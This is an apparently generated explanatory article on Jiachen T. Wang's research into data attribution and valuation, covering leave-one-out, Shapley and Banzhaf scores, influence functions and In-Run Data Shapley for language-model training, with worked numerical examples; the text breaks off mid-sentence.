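# Jiachen T. Wang on Data Attribution and the Value of Training Data

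## How a training example is given a value

Jiachen T. Wang is a machine-learning researcher who builds methods for estimating how much each training example contributed to a model. A training example is one item of the data a model learns from, such as a labelled photograph, a patient's record or a page of web text. Wang's field is called both data attribution and data valuation. Data attribution estimates how much each example influenced a trained model or one of its outputs. Data valuation scores each example, or each owner of data, for usefulness in training, and the same calculation can often be used for both.

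Developers can use such scores to clean data. Large datasets contain wrong labels and junk text, and nobody can read millions of documents to find them, so a ranking that puts the harmful items at the bottom shows developers where to look. Scores can also help explain a model. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Riedl (2026) traced the abilities of OLMo3-7B, an open language model, back to its training text using *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library that computes attributions for models with billions of parameters. Social reasoning and scientific reasoning drew on different regions of the text. The scores of single documents were too noisy to show this pattern, which appeared only after Riedl added them up over 576 combinations of topic and format.

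Data values can also be used to divide payments. Jia, Dao and colleagues, who wrote *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), were building a data market with a large American hospital. Patients would submit part of their medical records, analysts would pay to train models on them, and the payment had to be divided among the patients. Wang added privacy, safety and copyright protection as uses in *Fueling Responsible AI with Data Attribution*, a talk at the University of Chicago in February 2025.

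Scores used to clean a dataset only have to rank the bad examples near the bottom, but scores used to divide money have to be accurate and add up to the amount being divided.

Wang first worked on data valuation at Berkeley in the summer of 2020, according to Wang's CV, with Dawn Song and Ruoxi Jia. Jia, now at Virginia Tech, is still a close collaborator. Wang began a doctorate at Princeton under Prateek Mittal in September 2021. In March 2025 Wang became a student researcher at Google, working on data for the Gemini models, and received a doctoral fellowship from Apple. The next month, Wang's data attribution paper *Data Shapley in One Training Run* received an honorable mention at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In January 2026 Wang was a final-year doctoral candidate on the job market, according to Wang's home page. Wang published some earlier papers as Tianhao Wang,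 a name other researchers share.

### Utility and the leave-one-out score

Scoring a training example requires a utility function, written U, which measures how good a model is when trained on a given subset S of the data. Jia and colleagues break this into two steps, in which a learning algorithm trains a model on S and a performance measure, such as accuracy on test examples, grades that model. By convention, U is zero for the empty set, so utility means improvement over a baseline.

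An example's value therefore depends on the model, the task and the rest of the training data. *Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) gives the example of 1,000 patients whose histories are used to train a small neural network to predict heart disease. The same patient's record may be worth more or less if a simpler model replaces the network, or if the task is to predict the age at which the disease begins instead of whether it occurs. The record's value also depends on what data the other 999 patients supplied.

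The building block of every score in this field is the marginal contribution, the change in utility when one example i joins a subset S:

U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)

The simplest score uses this difference just once. The leave-one-out score is the utility lost when example i leaves the full training set D:

LOO(i) = U(D) − U(D without i)

Leave-one-out takes little computation by the standards of the field. With n examples, it requires n + 1 trainings, one on the full set and one for each removal. It also matches the everyday question of what would have happened without a given contribution. However, it works poorly when examples overlap.

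Suppose a training set contains three identical examples, any one of which raises accuracy by 0.6 over the baseline, and extra copies add nothing. Removing one example leaves accuracy unchanged, so each has a leave-one-out score of 0. But removing all three would lower accuracy by 0.6, so the scores account for none of the examples' combined value, and owners paid according to those scores would receive nothing.

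### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a different division in 1953, for games in which players cooperate and then have to split the winnings. In data valuation the players are training examples and the winnings are the utility of the full dataset. An example's Shapley value is an average of its marginal contributions, taken over every subset of the other examples:

φ(i) = Σ [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)] / [n × C(n − 1, k)]

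The sum runs over all subsets S that leave out i. Here k is the number of examples in S, and C(n − 1, k) is the number of such subsets of that size. The formula averages the marginal contributions within each subset size, from 0 to n − 1, and then averages those n averages, so every size gets equal weight.

Jia and colleagues give an equivalent description that is easier to picture. The examples arrive one at a time in a random order, and each is credited with the improvement it makes when added to those already there. An example's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

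The three copies can be added in six orders. The first copy added raises the score by 0.6, and the later two add nothing. Each copy comes first in two of the six orders, so its value is 0.6 × 2/6 = 0.2, and the three values add up to 0.6. The formula gives the same value because the empty subset has weight 1/3 and a marginal contribution of 0.6, and every other subset contributes 0.

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only score that obeys four rules, or axioms:

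- The scores of all examples add up to the utility of the full dataset.
- Two examples that make the same difference to every subset get the same score.
- An example that never changes the utility of any subset gets zero.
- If the utility is a sum of two parts, such as performance on two test questions, an example's score is the sum of its scores for the parts.

Ghorbani and Zou list only the last three rules and state that these already force the Shapley formula up to a constant multiplier. That claim is too strong, because the Banzhaf value also obeys those three and is not a multiple of the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every subset, while the Shapley value gives equal total weight to every subset size. Only the Shapley value also obeys the adding-up rule. A payment scheme needs that rule because it has a fixed sum to share out, but a search for bad labels does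 not.

The axioms also do not specify who the players are. Suppose one person owns two of the three copies and a second person owns the third. If each copy is a player, the first owner receives 0.4 and the second 0.2. If each owner is a player, they receive 0.3 each, because either owner's data alone would provide the full 0.6. Both divisions are correct Shapley values, and the mathematics does not determine which is fair. However, when each copy is scored separately, an owner gains by submitting duplicates.

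### Gradient updates and influence functions

The discussion so far has treated the learning algorithm as a black box that takes in data and returns a model. Much of Wang's later work examines how the model develops during training.

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. Its error on an example is called the loss. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the parameters change. At each training step, the computer draws a small batch of examples, calculates the gradient of the loss on that batch, and moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. A long run repeats this step many thousands of times.

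The simplest rule for the move is SGD, stochastic gradient descent:

new θ = θ − η × g

Here g is the average gradient over the batch and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Since g is an average, each example's part in the step is easy to read off: it is the example's own gradient, divided by the size of the batch and multiplied by η. Adam, the rule that language models more commonly use, in one variant or another, is less transparent. It keeps a running average m of past gradients and another, v, of their squares, and for each parameter it takes the step

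new θ = θ − η × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A parameter whose gradients have lately been large gets its steps scaled down. Under Adam, then, what an example does to the model depends on the rest of its batch and on everything that came before.

The timing of an example also matters because the model keeps changing. *OPUS* (2026) chooses training text at every step, because a filter that scores all the data once, before training begins, does not account for what the model has already learned.

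An influence function works from the other end. It is an estimate, made from the finished model, of what removing one example would have changed. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, which Wang co-wrote, credit Koh and Liang with turning this older statistical idea into a practical tool for attribution in 2017. The reasoning goes as follows. Imagine turning down the weight of example i in training by a tiny amount. The best parameters shift slightly, and calculus gives the size and direction of the shift. From the shift one can work out the change in the loss on validation data, which is text or other material held out of training. Stretching that tiny change to a full removal gives

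change in validation loss ≈ (1/n) × (validation gradient)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of example i)

where the superscript T marks a dot product and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the finished model. A positive result means that the example was helping.

Influence functions are attractive because they require no retraining, but their derivation assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss, which large networks seldom reach. It also assumes that the order of the data makes no difference. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) object in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that modern training, with its random batches and successive stages, is sensitive to order. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* that reweighting the examples that influence functions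 select is often little better than reweighting randomly chosen ones. Even a perfect influence function would share the flaw of the leave-one-out score it estimates, and would still give each of the three identical copies a value of 0.

### Data Shapley and its cost

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) traces the use of the Shapley value for training data to two 2019 papers, by Ghorbani and Zou and by Jia and colleagues. Both groups applied the definition literally, in a method called retraining-based Data Shapley. They trained models on many subsets of the data, graded each model, and averaged each example's marginal contributions.

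Ghorbani and Zou showed that the scores reflect real differences in how useful examples are. They took three datasets that contained wrong labels, trained a different kind of model on each, and inspected the examples from the lowest value upwards. Ranking by Shapley value found the bad labels with the fewest inspections. Leave-one-out scores did reasonably well with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, but were about as useful as checking at random with the other two models. In a second test, they used UK Biobank records to train a model on 500 patients with a given cancer and 500 without. Its predictions got worse when they removed patients starting with the most valuable, and improved when they started with the least valuable.

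A low value does not prove that data is bad, however. When Ghorbani and Zou valued 22 British health centres by their usefulness for predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham centre received a clearly negative value. They explain that age was the strongest predictor in the population as a whole, but in Nottingham the diagnosed and the healthy did not differ significantly in age. The centre's records were unlike the rest but may have been perfectly accurate. A scheme that paid strictly by Shapley value would still charge the centre for them.

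All this work used small models and at most a few thousand patients because of the amount of computation required. A set of n examples has 2^n subsets, and each needs its own trained model. Ten examples require 1,024 trainings, thirty require more than a billion, and 1,000 require a number of trainings that is 302 digits long.

Nobody computes the exact value at that size, so both papers estimate it by sampling. Ghorbani and Zou add the examples one by one in a random order, retrain each time, and record each improvement. They repeat this with new orders and average each example's improvements. Once the model is about as good as the one trained on everything, they stop retraining and count the remaining contributions in that order as zero. With the three copies, they would stop right after the first.

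Sampling greatly reduces the number of trainings needed, but the number is still large. Jia and colleagues calculate that plain sampling of orders needs a number of trainings that grows like n² log n, where n is the number of examples. They found a more efficient method, which grades random groups of examples and grows like n (log n)². Leaving out constant factors, 1,000 examples would need about seven million trainings with the first method and about 48,000 with the second. They also proposed shortcuts that rely on stronger assumptions. One uses influence functions and gives up any guarantee on the error. Another gives every example an equal share, which is a good approximation if the learning algorithm is stable, meaning that no single example can change the model much. Jia and colleagues note that such stability is hard to prove for deep networks.

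Exact methods have since improved for some models. *Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the retraining when only a few training points can affect a given prediction, as in a classifier that looks up the nearest known cases. In a language model, every training example adjusts parameters that all predictions share, so no prediction depends on only a few examples. A developer who can afford to train such a model once cannot afford to train it 48,000 times, and a real training set has far more than 1,000 examples.

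Neural networks start from random parameters and see their batches in random order, so training twice on the same subset gives somewhat different utilities. This difference is often larger than the marginal contribution of one example, so training once per subset is not enough to measure that contribution reliably.

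## Data Banzhaf: scores that survive random training, 2022 to 2024

Neural-network training is random, so scoring the same data twice can produce two different rankings. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) measured how much the rankings differ. They took 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and mislabelled a tenth of them. They computed each kind of score from 50,000 utilities and repeated the training behind those utilities with five random seeds, which gave them five sets of scores for the same images.

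They then followed 20 of the images, 5 of them mislabelled, across the five runs. They measured agreement between runs with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average was about 0.001 for leave-one-out scores and 0.038 for Shapley values. The scores of the mislabelled images overlapped heavily with those of the clean ones. Across the whole dataset, fewer than 10% of the images in the top half in any one run stayed there in all five. Chance alone would give about 6%.

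Wang and Jia looked for a way to weight marginal contributions that would be less sensitive to noise from random training. Training many models on each subset and averaging their results would also reduce the noise, but it would multiply the computation required, which is already too much.

### The Banzhaf value

The Shapley value belongs to the semivalues, a family of scores that satisfy Shapley's fairness rules but need not add up to the total. Every semivalue is a weighted average of an example's marginal contributions to subsets of the other examples, and the weights depend only on subset size. Leave-one-out is the extreme case, with all the weight on the subset that contains every other example.

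The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight:

β(i) = Σ [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)] / 2^(n − 1)

The sum runs over the 2^(n − 1) subsets that leave out i. Lionel Penrose devised the measure in 1946 to study voting power, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1964.

For the three identical examples of the previous section, four subsets leave out any given copy, and adding that copy yields the gain of 0.6 only when the subset is empty. Each copy's Banzhaf value is therefore 0.6/4 = 0.15, and the three values sum to 0.45 instead of 0.6. Copying also gains an owner nothing in this case. If two owners hold one copy each, both receive 0.3. An owner who submits a second copy still receives 0.3 in total, although the other owner's value falls to 0.15. Under Shapley, submitting the second copy would raise the first owner's share from 0.3 to 0.4.

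The two scores differ most in the weight they give to very small and very large subsets. With ten examples, a marginal contribution to the empty set has a weight of 1/10 in the Shapley value and 1/512 in the Banzhaf value. Nearly half of the Banzhaf weight falls on subsets of four or five other examples.

### The safety margin

Wang and Jia compare semivalues by their safety margin, which measures how much the utilities can be disturbed before a ranking may reverse. Suppose example i is better than example j, in the sense that swapping j for i raises utility by at least t on average at every subset size. The safety margin is the smallest disturbance that can erase i's lead in the least favourable case. The size of a disturbance is the square root of the summed squares of the changes to all 2^n utilities.

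To compare i with j, a semivalue takes each subset S that contains neither, and weighs the utility of S plus i against the utility of S plus j. If a(S) is the weight on that comparison, Wang and Jia's margin is

t × Σ a(S) / √(Σ a(S)²)

The fraction equals 1 when all the weight is on a single subset, which is the leave-one-out case. It reaches its maximum, √N, when N subsets have equal weight. There are 2^(n − 2) subsets without i and j, so the Banzhaf value has a margin of t × 2^(n/2 − 1), and no semivalue has a larger one. Intuitively, the smallest disturbance that changes a ranking targets the utilities with the most weight, and with equal weights no utility has more weight than the others.

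| Score | Where the weight goes | Margin with 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | The largest subset only | t |
| Shapley | Equally to each subset size | about 5.8t |
| Banzhaf | Equally to each subset | 16t |

These published margins are too large by a factor of √2, because the proof accounts for only one of the two utilities in each comparison. A leave-one-out gap of t closes if one utility falls by t/2 and the other rises by t/2, a disturbance of about 0.71t. The error affects every semivalue equally, so their ranking by margin does not change.

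The Banzhaf margin grows exponentially with the number of examples, n, but so does the total noise. If utilities are typically off by e, the total noise over all 2^n subsets is e × 2^(n/2). This equals the published Banzhaf margin when e = t/2 (about 0.35t after the correction), whatever the size of the dataset. The same calculation for Shapley gives 0.18t with 10 examples and only 0.013t with 20.

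This advantage is limited. If every utility is off by less than t/2, no semivalue, including leave-one-out, can rank j above i. The Banzhaf value helps when noise is modest on average but large on the few subsets that another score weights heavily. In a large dataset t is usually tiny, so real training noise can easily exceed t/2, and the theorem then gives no guarantee.

Even so, the Banzhaf rankings in the CIFAR-10 experiment had an average correlation of 0.856 between runs. Averaging each score over many subsets partly cancels the random noise, and Wang and Jia's method of estimating the value also helps.

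### Reusing every trained model

A simple way to estimate a Banzhaf value is to draw random subsets without example i, train once with i and once without, and average the differences. Each pair of trainings yields information about one example only, so the whole procedure has to start again for the next. Wang and Jia's Maximum Sample Reuse estimator avoids this:

1. Draw random subsets of the data, flipping a fair coin for each example to decide whether it goes in.
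2. Train one model on each subset and record its utility.
3. For each example, split the recorded utilities into those of subsets that contain it and those of subsets that do not.
4. Subtract the second group's average from the first group's.

Suppose there are 2,000 examples and each needs 500 trainings with it and 500 without. The simple method takes two million trainings. With Maximum Sample Reuse, 1,000 trainings give every example about 500 of each, because all 2,000 examples share the same models. For n examples and an error of at most ε in every score, the number of trainings grows like log(n)/ε² instead of n log(n)/ε², a saving of a factor of n.

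The subtraction works because a fair coin makes every subset equally likely, as the Banzhaf value requires. Shapley weights vary with subset size, and Wang and Jia prove that the same subtraction cannot yield Shapley values, however the subsets are drawn. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) estimates Banzhaf values another way, by regression on sampled subsets.

Part of the gap between 0.856 and 0.038 comes from the estimators. For Shapley, Wang and Jia added images one at a time in random orders, and 50,000 utilities cover only about 25 orders of 2,000 images. Each Shapley value therefore averaged about 25 noisy differences, while each Banzhaf value used all 50,000 utilities. Wang and Jia acknowledge that the estimators affect the result and say they used the best known one for each score. The comparison is still fair for someone with a fixed computing budget, but it does not isolate the effect of the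 weights.

### Finding wrong labels

A ranking can be stable and still be wrong, so Wang and Jia also tested whether mislabelled examples ended up at the bottom. On 13 datasets, they corrupted a tenth of the labels and flagged the tenth of the examples with the lowest scores. They report F1, which combines the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples that are flagged. Random flagging would score about 0.1.

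On CIFAR-10, the Banzhaf value scored 0.22 and the Shapley value 0.152, which corresponds to finding about 44 and 30 of the 200 wrong labels among 2,000 images. Both methods therefore missed most of the wrong labels. The Banzhaf value scored lower than the Shapley value on the Fraud dataset (0.47 to 0.65) and on Wind (0.36 to 0.57).

Banzhaf did better than Shapley on all four of the larger datasets. On the nine small ones, which had about 200 examples each, Banzhaf did better on four, Shapley did better on four, and they tied on one. The estimator may again be part of the reason Shapley did relatively better on the small datasets. The budget of 100,000 utilities allowed about 500 random orders for a set of 200 examples but only 50 for a set of 2,000, so the Shapley estimates were less accurate on the larger sets.

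Wang and Jia also used the scores as weights, so that training drew on high-value examples more often. Banzhaf weights gave the best or joint best accuracy on 11 of the 13 datasets, usually by a small margin. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 63.5% for Shapley weights and 60.9% for equal weights. None of these datasets had more than 2,000 examples, and the method requires thousands of separate trainings, so the experiments provide little evidence about large language models.

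### Is the Banzhaf value always the most robust?

Li and Yu (2023), in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, object that a different score can be more stable than the Banzhaf value when the noise has a known structure. In a weighted Banzhaf value, each other example joins the subset with probability w. The ordinary Banzhaf value has w = 0.5, and leave-one-out has w = 1. Maximum Sample Reuse works for the whole family.

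Their argument depends on a noise model with three parameters. Two set how the variance of a utility changes as examples enter or leave the subset, and the third sets how strongly the noise is correlated across subsets. Under this model, they prove that the most robust semivalue is always a weighted Banzhaf value, and they give a formula for w. If small subsets are noisier than large ones, w rises above 0.5 and shifts weight towards the large ones. If noise does not depend on subset size, w is 0.5, which gives the ordinary Banzhaf value.

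In Li and Yu's tests on 20 datasets, the best weighted value ranked data more consistently than the ordinary one on 19 and tied on the other. On the Gas dataset, for example, the correlation between runs was 0.959 with w = 0.05 and 0.729 with w = 0.5. But Li and Yu picked the best w for each dataset after seeing the results. Their formula for w needs an estimate of the noise, which they could fit only for problems with ten training examples. For those problems, the formula gave a w of about 0.53.

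Wang and Jia had already considered a definition tied to the noise and rejected it. They showed that the noise distribution is hard to work out even for a linear model with one parameter, and an exact treatment would need it for all 2^n subsets. Noise can also come from hardware faults, software bugs or deliberate attacks, which nobody can describe in advance. They therefore chose a worst-case guarantee, but conceded that it may be too cautious when the source of the noise is known.

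Li and Yu's results still support the original comparison with Shapley, since the ordinary Banzhaf value was more consistent than the Shapley value on all 20 of their datasets. It also found more wrong labels on the Wind dataset, scoring 0.618 to Shapley's 0.359, whereas Shapley had done better there in Wang and Jia's test. Li and Yu used a different set-up, with 1,000 examples, a fifth of the labels wrong and a simpler model, so which score does better depends on more than the dataset. Consistency also doesn't guarantee quality, since on the dataset 2dplanes w = 0.8 gave the most consistent ranking but w = 0.05 was best at detecting wrong labels.

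Computing Banzhaf values no longer requires sampling when the model is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by a vote among the k closest training examples. An example matters only when it enters that group and changes the outcome. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to count the subsets in which this happens without listing them. When all votes count equally, computing exact Banzhaf values for n training examples takes time that grows as nk², and k is usually below 10.

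Zhang and colleagues also added randomly labelled points far from the test cases. The new points had Banzhaf values of zero and didn't change the Banzhaf values of the original data, but they cut the original data's total Shapley value by more than 25%. A distant point can still be among the nearest neighbours when the subset is very small, and Shapley gives such subsets much more weight than Banzhaf does. In a data market, a seller could exploit this by submitting worthless data.

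### Choosing a training set

Developers often shrink a training set by keeping the examples with the highest data values. This assumes that the sum of the values in a set predicts how useful the set is. Wang and four co-authors examined that assumption in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*.

They prove that Shapley values select the best set when the data divide cleanly into good and bad, meaning that replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers utility, whatever else is in the subset. If there are k good examples, they receive the k highest scores. Shapley values also select the best set of every size if each example has a fixed weight and utility depends only on the sum of the weights and rises with it.

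Their experiments fit this account. On clean datasets, sets chosen by Shapley value were about as good as random sets, sometimes worse, and much worse than the best random sets. After the researchers corrupted a large share of the labels, sets chosen by Shapley value matched or beat the best of 50,000 random sets of the same size.

They prove that, without assumptions about the utility function, no rule based only on Shapley values can guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss when choosing the better of two sets. This is because n scores summarise 2^n − 1 utilities, so very different utility functions can produce identical scores.

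Their example has three clients who supply data, and a validation set drawn equally from sources A, B and C. In the first case, each client holds data from a different source, and any two clients together reach a utility of 2/3. In the second case, clients 1 and 2 both hold data from A and B, while client 3 holds data from C. Clients 1 and 2 together reach 2/3, but clients 1 and 3 together reach 1. Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases, so a buyer who can afford data from only two clients cannot tell from these scores which pair to choose. The Banzhaf values are also 1/3 in both cases, and the theorem extends to them.

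The coin-toss result concerns the worst possible utility function, and selection may work better with real ones. The researchers suggest a check that reuses the models already trained to estimate the scores. It fits a function in which each example has a fixed weight, and a poor fit is a reason to distrust the selection. The check predicted success well among versions of the same dataset with different amounts of label noise, but the researchers are less sure that it works across different kinds of data.

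Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, point out that the highest-scoring examples may be duplicates or may all come from one class. To address this, they compute a separate Shapley value for each validation example and build the training set step by step, giving less credit for further help with validation examples that the chosen data already handle well. They report that this substantially improves selection.

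## In-Run Data Shapley: attribution within a single training run, 2024 to 2026

Retraining-based Shapley and Banzhaf scores average an example's contribution over many models, so they measure how useful the example tends to be to a learning algorithm. A company that has trained and released a language model usually wants to know how much each text contributed to that particular model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025; first preprint 2024) introduced In-Run Data Shapley to measure this. The method computes the scores while the model trains and needs no retraining.

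Focusing on a single run also removes an ambiguity. Developers normally adjust settings such as the learning rate to the amount of data, so it is unclear whether a model trained on a tenth of the data should keep the settings chosen for all of it. A single run has only one group of settings. Its scores are also free of the random variation that Wang and Jia found between repeated trainings. A second run with a new random seed would produce different scores, but they would describe a different model.

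Wang and colleagues accept that averages over many training runs are better suited to judging data quality, because data quality concerns the algorithm in general. They recommend in-run scores for explaining a particular model, although their main experiment uses them to clean data.

### Scoring one update

The method scores each update separately. For update t, take any subset S of the batch and calculate how far the validation loss L would fall if only S took part:

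U(S) = L(θ) − L(θ − η × Σ g_j)

Here θ is the model's actual parameters just before the update, g_j is the gradient of example j, and the sum runs over S. The learning rate η includes the division by batch size. A fall in loss counts as positive. The paper's printed definition has the opposite sign, but Wang and colleagues treat positive scores as helpful.

A batch of 16 has 65,536 subsets, which is too many to try at every update. However, one update moves the parameters only slightly, so a Taylor approximation works well. The first-order version treats the loss as a straight slope near the current parameters. Each example then adds the same amount to the utility whichever others are present, and that amount is its Shapley value:

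φ(i) ≈ η × (g_val · g_i)

The dot product of the validation gradient g_val and the training gradient g_i is positive when a gradient step that lowers the loss on the training example also lowers the loss on the validation data.

The second-order version includes curvature:

φ(i) ≈ η × (g_val · g_i) − (η²/2) × g_iᵀ H Σ g_j

H is the Hessian, the matrix of the validation loss's curvatures, and the sum now runs over the whole batch.

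Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the validation gradient is (1, 0.5), and the batch holds two examples with gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 1). The first-order scores are 0.1 × 2 = 0.20 and 0.1 × (−1 + 0.5) = −0.05, so the first example helped and the second hurt. If H is the identity matrix, the second-order scores are 0.19 and −0.05. They add up to 0.14, which is exactly how far a loss with that curvature would fall, while the first-order scores add up to 0.15.

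The second-order term also lowers the scores of duplicates. If the batch contains another copy of the first example, each copy scores 0.17, while the first-order score stays at 0.20. Wang and colleagues describe this as sharing credit among similar examples in the training set, but the term sums only over the current batch. When two copies fall in different batches, the earlier one can lower the later one's score only through its effect on the model.

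The Shapley and Banzhaf values give the same first-order and second-order formulas. At first order, an example's marginal contribution is the same for every subset. At second order, its average contribution depends only on how often each other example is already present, which is half the time under both rules.

An example's In-Run Data Shapley score is the sum of its scores over the updates in which it appeared. Under SGD, the scores of all examples add up to the total fall in validation loss during the run, apart from approximation error.

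Pruthi and colleagues had already proposed the first-order score in 2020, under the name TracIn-Ideal. It seemed to require too much computation, so they used a substitute calculated from a few saved versions of the model. Wang and colleagues showed that TracIn-Ideal can be interpreted as a Shapley value and found a fast way to calculate it.

### The ghost dot-product

Both formulas need the gradient of each training example, which ordinary training does not produce. A backward pass, which works back through the network's layers to calculate gradients, gives only the total for the batch. Computing separate gradients would take one pass per example, and each gradient for GPT-2 small would contain 124 million numbers.

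Wang and colleagues get the dot products without forming the gradients, by adapting a technique from privacy-preserving training. Consider a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. For one example, the gradient for those weights comes from two much shorter vectors: the layer's input, a, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, b. Each entry of the full gradient is one entry of a times one entry of b. The dot product of two examples' gradients therefore simplifies to

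(a₁ · a₂) × (b₁ · b₂)

In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, this replaces a dot product of length 589,824 with two of length 768. Training already computes a and b, so the extra work is small. The program adds the validation text to the batch for the backward pass but leaves it out of the parameter update. For text, a and b hold a vector for every token (a word or part of a word), and the program multiplies them in whichever order takes less memory. Second-order scores need one more backward pass.

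Wang and colleagues measured the speed of training GPT-2 small on a single A100 graphics processor:

| Method | Training examples per second |
|---|---|
| Normal training, no scores | 76.2 |
| First-order scores, ghost method | 70.5 |
| Second-order scores, ghost method | 34.4 |
| First-order scores, direct computation | 4.2 |
| Second-order scores, direct computation | 1.8 |

First-order scoring slows training by about 7.5%, and second-order scoring slows it by more than half. The paper's text reports a speedup of more than 30 times over direct computation, but by these measurements the speedup is about 17 times for first-order scores and 19 times for second-order scores.

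### Accuracy and data cleaning

To test the Taylor approximation, Wang and colleagues took a GPT-2 run at its 3,500th update and estimated the Shapley values of the 16 examples in the batch by adding them in 1,000 random orders. The first-order scores had a typical error of about 0.0003. In further tests, their rank correlation with the estimated values was 0.99 at a learning rate of 0.0006, the highest used in the training runs, and 0.79 at 0.005, which is far above normal for pretraining.

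The approximation is therefore accurate for a single update. The test does not show whether a high total score means the final model would have been worse without the example.

The main experiment used the Pile, a large public text collection that its makers had already filtered. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on a random part of it and scored each text against the Pile's validation set. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order scores. A new model trained without those texts reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer updates than the original. Cleaning with influence functions also helped, but slightly less. Results were similar for Pythia-410M, a model about three times as large.

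*Data Shapley in One Training Run* used less data than its main text suggests. The main text describes a subset of about 10 billion tokens, but the appendix describes a scoring run of 20,000 updates, each on 16 texts of up to 1,024 tokens, which is at most 328 million tokens. The project page gives 160,000 texts and about 160 million tokens, which matches the 10,000 updates of the second run. The speed-up therefore concerns an early stage of training. The scoring run was also twice as long as the second run, so the cleaning saves computation only if developers reuse the cleaned data.

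Some of the texts with negative values were plainly useless, such as long strings of meaningless digits and medical papers containing only blank space. Others looked normal, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these got negative values because they differed from the validation data. The same may be true of the British health centre that had a negative value in Ghorbani and Zou's study.

Wang and colleagues also compared methods on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them mislabelled. They measured the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen mislabelled image below a correctly labelled one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In-Run Data Shapley scored 0.68, influence functions 0.65, and retraining-based Data Shapley 0.58 with 1,000 training runs. The best method, at 0.76, computes Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of the network.

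Choosing training data by score worked less well. Keeping only the 20% of images with the highest In-Run Data Shapley scores gave an accuracy of about 34%, compared with 35% for a random choice. Keeping the top 60% beat random choice by nearly two percentage points.

### Scores for SGD, models trained with Adam

The formulas assume SGD, but Wang and colleagues trained their models with Adam or its close variant AdamW, which rescale every parameter's step.

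This can change an example's score from harmful to helpful. If Adam divides steps by 2 for the first parameter and by 0.5 for the second, and we ignore its memory of past gradients, the first-order scores in the two-example batch above change from 0.20 and −0.05 to 0.10 and 0.05. The mismatch also breaks the adding-up rule, because SGD-based scores add up to the loss reduction from hypothetical SGD steps, one from each point on Adam's path, which differs from the reduction Adam achieved.

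Wang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and defend SGD as a practical stand-in that worked in their experiments. They explain that Adam-based scores are hard to compute without forming every gradient. Their cleaning result partly supports this defence, since removing texts with negative SGD-based scores sped up training with AdamW, but detecting blank pages is easier than dividing credit among good texts.

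*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for Adam. It holds Adam's record of past gradients fixed during each update, so the update is again approximately a sum over examples. Before taking the dot product, the method rescales each training gradient as Adam would. On GPT-2 small, training with this method ran at about 95% of normal speed.

They report that SGD-based scores have a correlation of only 0.11 with true contributions under Adam, while their corrected scores exceed 0.99. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the corrected scores were tested against the actual change in utility from single Adam updates. On that same test, within one run, the SGD-based scores reached a correlation of 0.84, although the paper's introduction gives 0.74.

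It is less clear what the 0.11 measures, because the text describes a comparison between scores from separate SGD and Adam runs, while a figure caption describes one between SGD-based scores and true utility under Adam. If the runs were separate, ordinary training randomness could explain part of the disagreement. It could also explain part of the disagreement in the retraining test, where Shapley values under SGD and Adam had a correlation of 0.058. Wang and Jia had found a correlation of about 0.04 between retraining-based Shapley scores even when only the random seed changed.

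The 0.84 figure suggests that SGD is a rough but workable substitute for a single update, though Ding and colleagues found that its accuracy varied with the learning rate.

Ding and colleagues' data-cleaning test does not show whether the correction matters in practice, because they did not use both kinds of score to clean data for the same AdamW-trained model. With Adam-based scores and AdamW training, removing the lowest-scoring tenth of a set of film-review sentences gave an accuracy of 88.8%, against 87.0% for random removal. With SGD-based scores and SGD training, the figures were 83.9% and 81.3%.

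### How an early example changes later updates

Adding up single updates also ignores an example's effect on later updates. If an example had been missing from update 100, update 101 would have started from different parameters, and so would every update after it. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) writes several attribution methods as one formula, with a term that carries an example's effect forward through training. For first-order In-Run Data Shapley, this term leaves the effect unchanged.

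A model with a single parameter θ illustrates the problem. Let the training and validation losses both be θ²/2, start at θ = 1, and take two SGD steps with a learning rate of 0.5, each on a copy of the same example. The parameter moves to 0.5 and then to 0.25. The loss falls by 0.375 in the first step and by 0.094 in the second, which are the exact in-run scores of the two copies. Removing either copy would leave the model at θ = 0.5, with a loss 0.094 higher than when it trains on both. The two copies therefore matter equally to the final model, although the first has four times the score of the second. The in-run scores do add up to the whole fall in loss, while the two removal effects add up to less than half of it.

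The effect of removing an example from one update and then continuing with the same data in the same order is called trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence. Hara and colleagues introduced the idea in 2019. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, a companion paper to the one on In-Run Data Shapley, Wang and colleagues made it practical to estimate for larger models. For an example in update s, they use the approximation

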